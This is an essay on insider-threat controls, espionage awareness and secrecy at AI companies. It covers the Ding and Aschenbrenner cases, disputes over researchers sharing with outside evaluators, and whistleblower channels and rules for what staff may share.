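The company's own AI tools have to follow the same permissions. Reuters reports that Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

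Separate project groups, often called compartments, apply the same idea to whole teams. One group might know how the company prepares its training data and another how it schedules the training, so no ordinary member of either could describe the full method. A few people still have to know how the parts fit together, which makes them obvious targets for spies. Compartments also fail if people casually discuss their work with other groups.

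Requiring two people to approve the export of a sensitive file prevents anyone from exporting it alone. A thief then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, who may be easy to find. Prosecutors said that another employee scanned Ding's badge at his office to make it look as if he was there while he was in China, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. That employee may have seen it as a harmless favour. Approvers should therefore have to record what the file is for, and their careers should not depend on the person asking.

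Monitoring is supposed to catch what the other controls miss, but it can be slow. Google first noticed Ding's activity in December 2023, about 19 months after he started, according to CBS News' *U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that an expanded indictment accused him of uploading more than 1,000 files between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, an average of about three a day. An alarm set to trigger at 100 uploads in a day might not have gone off all year. One that added up each person's uploads over several months would have had a better chance of catching him, and blocking uploads to personal accounts would have been better than either alarm.

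Companies should also check an employee's recent activity as soon as they resign. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* reports that xAI found Li's alleged copying in a routine security review after he had left. He resigned on 28 July and his last day was 1 August, so a check on the day he resigned might have found it while he still worked there.

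Even a good monitoring system will mostly flag innocent people, because few employees steal secrets. Suppose that five of a company's 5,000 employees are stealing secrets, and that the system flags 80 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag four thieves and about 50 innocent people. Investigators will do much less damage if they treat a flag as a reason to ask a polite question than if they treat it as evidence of guilt.

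### Spies at the playground

None of these controls stops an employee from describing her work to a friendly stranger. Companies therefore train staff to recognise espionage, and the Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint describes OpenAI's training. In one scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and gradually asks about work. Trainers also warn about seduction, and tell the story of a US diplomat in Russia to whom spies sent a blonde woman with champagne, then a redhead, then a young man. Other warnings cover people who offer money or listen in cafés.

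OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited a cleaner. It repeats the advice on Slack. Employees of Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

The Journal reports no measure of whether this training works. The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health found that training cut clicks only slightly, and a patient spy who brings a child to the playground is probably harder to recognise than a fake parking ticket. But a vivid story may be easier to remember than an online course, and it takes little effort to tell. The instruction to report odd conversations is probably the most useful part, since three employees who each had a slightly strange chat may have met the same person. To test the training, a company could count these reports and hire actors to make a few approaches to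 staff who have agreed to take part.

Some suspicion is hard to avoid once people have heard such stories. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that sells security assessments, told the Journal that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there", but he offers no evidence for the number. A company that repeats such a claim to its staff is asking them to look for spies among their colleagues.

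### What secrecy costs research

Two organisations working on AI alignment tried secrecy earlier, mainly because they feared their ideas would help others build dangerous AI. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to publish them. One reason was to let researchers follow an idea without worrying at every step whether it was safe to share. Soares accepted that the policy would make it harder to get feedback and to recruit.

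Two years later, MIRI reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the main research programme behind the policy had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their focus. MIRI did not blame secrecy, and ambitious research often fails even when it is public. But outsiders had seen little of the work, so they could not correct it in progress or learn much from its failure.

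Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017, wrote in 2021 that MIRI had told her and her colleagues not to ask each other what they were working on, because answering might reveal the existence of a secret project. This is one person's account of the period before the announcement. If it is accurate, the rule removed the easiest way for colleagues to notice each other's mistakes.

In July 2022, the London AI start-up Conjecture published a more detailed scheme, *Conjecture: Internal Infohazard Policy*. An infohazard is information that could cause harm if it spreads. The policy sorted projects into secret ones, known only to named people; private ones, known to a defined group; and public ones. This is better than a general habit of caution because an employee can look up who may know what. Conjecture still published some of its research, so the policy did not silence it altogether.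 There seems to be no public evidence of whether the policy prevented any harm, and such evidence would be hard to get because prevented leaks are hard to observe.

Both organisations were small and were mostly trying to control what they told others, whereas a large AI company also has to worry about spies among thousands of employees. But it loses critics in the same way when it restricts access. Suppose each person who reads a plan for training a model has a 2 per cent chance of noticing a particular safety problem. The chance that at least one reader will notice it is 98 per cent if 200 people read the plan, but only 18 per cent if ten do.

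A company can recover much of this by choosing a few extra readers well. If it adds five safety specialists from other teams, each with a 20 per cent chance of noticing the problem, the chance that at least one reader notices it rises to 73 per cent, with only 15 readers in total. So every secret project should have some readers whose job is to find faults in it and who do not report to its leader.

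### Suspicion of foreign staff

Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi. Some Trump administration officials see employing Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness in itself. But China supplies much of the world's best AI talent, according to the Journal, so a company that treats these employees as suspects may lose people it badly needs.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal secrets. Suppose employees of one nationality are three times as likely to steal secrets as everyone else, at three in 10,000 a year instead of one. In any year, 9,997 of every 10,000 of them would still be innocent. If they make up a fifth of the staff, they account for about 43 per cent of thefts, so a company that watches only them will miss the majority.

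The US government's China Initiative led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022, according to The Wire China. A company can reduce the risk of wrongly suspecting foreign employees by basing its alerts on actions, such as uploads to a personal account, and by checking whether investigators clear foreign employees of wrongdoing more often than others. A higher rate would suggest that investigators are opening cases against foreigners on weaker evidence.

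### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI concerned both foreign espionage and dissent. In 2023 he wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company, and he later shared it with some board members, according to Reuters. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi reports Aschenbrenner's claim that HR then gave him an official warning and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. Aschenbrenner also says that when OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, it told him the memo was why it had fired him rather than warning him again.

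OpenAI said he had leaked information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that the dismissal followed an internal investigation, but did not specify what he had allegedly leaked. OpenAI told the New York Times later that year that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

Aschenbrenner gave his version of the leak to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He said he had removed a sensitive detail from a document of his own ideas about safety and security, then sent it to three outside researchers. He said this was normal at OpenAI at the time. He also said that when he asked what was confidential in the document, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

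Both sides could be partly right. He may have broken a rule that many colleagues also broke, and OpenAI may have enforced it against him because he had annoyed people. An independent reviewer could test this by checking what happened to other employees who sent similar documents to outsiders but did not write to the board.

### Three researchers and an evaluator

A similar dispute broke out in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 1 October the company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

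After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had let METR staff and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR study its agents in its offices for six days. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Korbak was their technical contact. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR but gave no further details. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. The researchers' open letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests.

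The letter also denies that the three researchers were the source of an article in The Information about security concerns, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026). It warns that the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up.

OpenAI replied that the researchers had violated "clear policies" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". In its statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says that it forgives good-faith mistakes, has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and is finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

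The researchers' public comments support each side a little. In September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated open criticism for some weeks, which counts against the idea that it dismissed people for any dissent. But the dismissals came soon after that criticism, and OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared or which rule they broke.

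OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping the details private, including the researchers' own privacy, but the remaining staff must then guess where the limit is. Even if the three researchers did everything OpenAI says they did, an engineer answering a question from METR may decide that a short reply is safest.

### Reporting channels

A protected reporting channel gives staff a way to raise a concern without going to their manager or the press. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, members of Congress asked whether OpenAI followed the non-retaliation rules it required of its suppliers. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan also asked that year for details of its protections for whistleblowers. That October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which included an anonymous hotline.

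California has since made such channels compulsory for the largest AI developers. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to let employees who work on serious risks report dangers anonymously, and to send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. The updates are a good answer to the complaint, which Kirlappos and colleagues also heard, that reports seem to vanish. But the law mainly covers catastrophic dangers, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would probably not protect an engineer who reports that research notes are open to the whole company.

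Reporting channels are the best supported of the designs considered here, although the evidence comes from other industries. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020) found that US public companies with more internal reports later had fewer government fines and lawsuits. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented the trouble, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. It is still evidence against the view, held by some managers, that a high number of reports is a sign of a disloyal workforce.

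A reporting channel does little to protect an employee whose company can dismiss her for another reason. By his own account, Aschenbrenner received a warning for going to the board, one of the most official channels a company has. A company could therefore require approval from people outside management before dismissing anyone who has made a safety or security report in the past year. These reviewers would see the confidential evidence, which the public can't, and could compare the case with how the company had treated other employees.

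### Outside recipients and written rules

Some concerns are about the people who run the internal channel. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. If the company names the recipient in advance, employees know whom they may talk to and the company knows where its secrets have gone.

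Since 1976, US pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to an outside body, NASA. It removes their names before the regulator sees the reports, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. The system has collected a great many reports, so people evidently trust it. Its effect on accidents is harder to determine, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

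A report at an AI company may contain a secret that a foreign government wants, a problem airlines mostly don't have. A small non-profit holding such reports would be an attractive target for spies. Evaluators can reduce the risk by reading documents on the company's machines, as METR's staff could during their six days at OpenAI, and taking away only their conclusions.

Written rules on what staff may share with evaluators would address the October dispute most directly. The rules below are one possible version.

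| Material | May an employee share it with a contracted evaluator? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Her own opinion of the company's safety work | Yes | Nobody needs to approve it |
| Records of what a model did in a test | Yes, after removing passwords and customers' data | The employee |
| How a safeguard works | Yes, on the company's machines | The technical contact, within two working days |
| Training methods and model weights | Only if the evaluation can't be done without them | The heads of security and safety together |

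The deadline in the third row prevents the company from blocking an evaluation by never answering. The company should not dismiss an employee who followed the rules, even if it later regrets what she shared. Anthropic has taken a step towards this protection by agreeing that its employees may give METR confidential information. Nobody appears to have measured whether such rules make conversations franker or reduce leaks, and the first agreements are too recent for anyone to know.

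A company can at least test whether its rules are clear to its staff. It could describe ten situations, such as an evaluator texting to ask why a test failed, to 20 employees and ask each one whether the rules allow an answer. The legal department would answer the same questions separately. If the employees split ten to ten on a situation, the company should rewrite the rule that covers it before dismissing anyone for breaking that rule.
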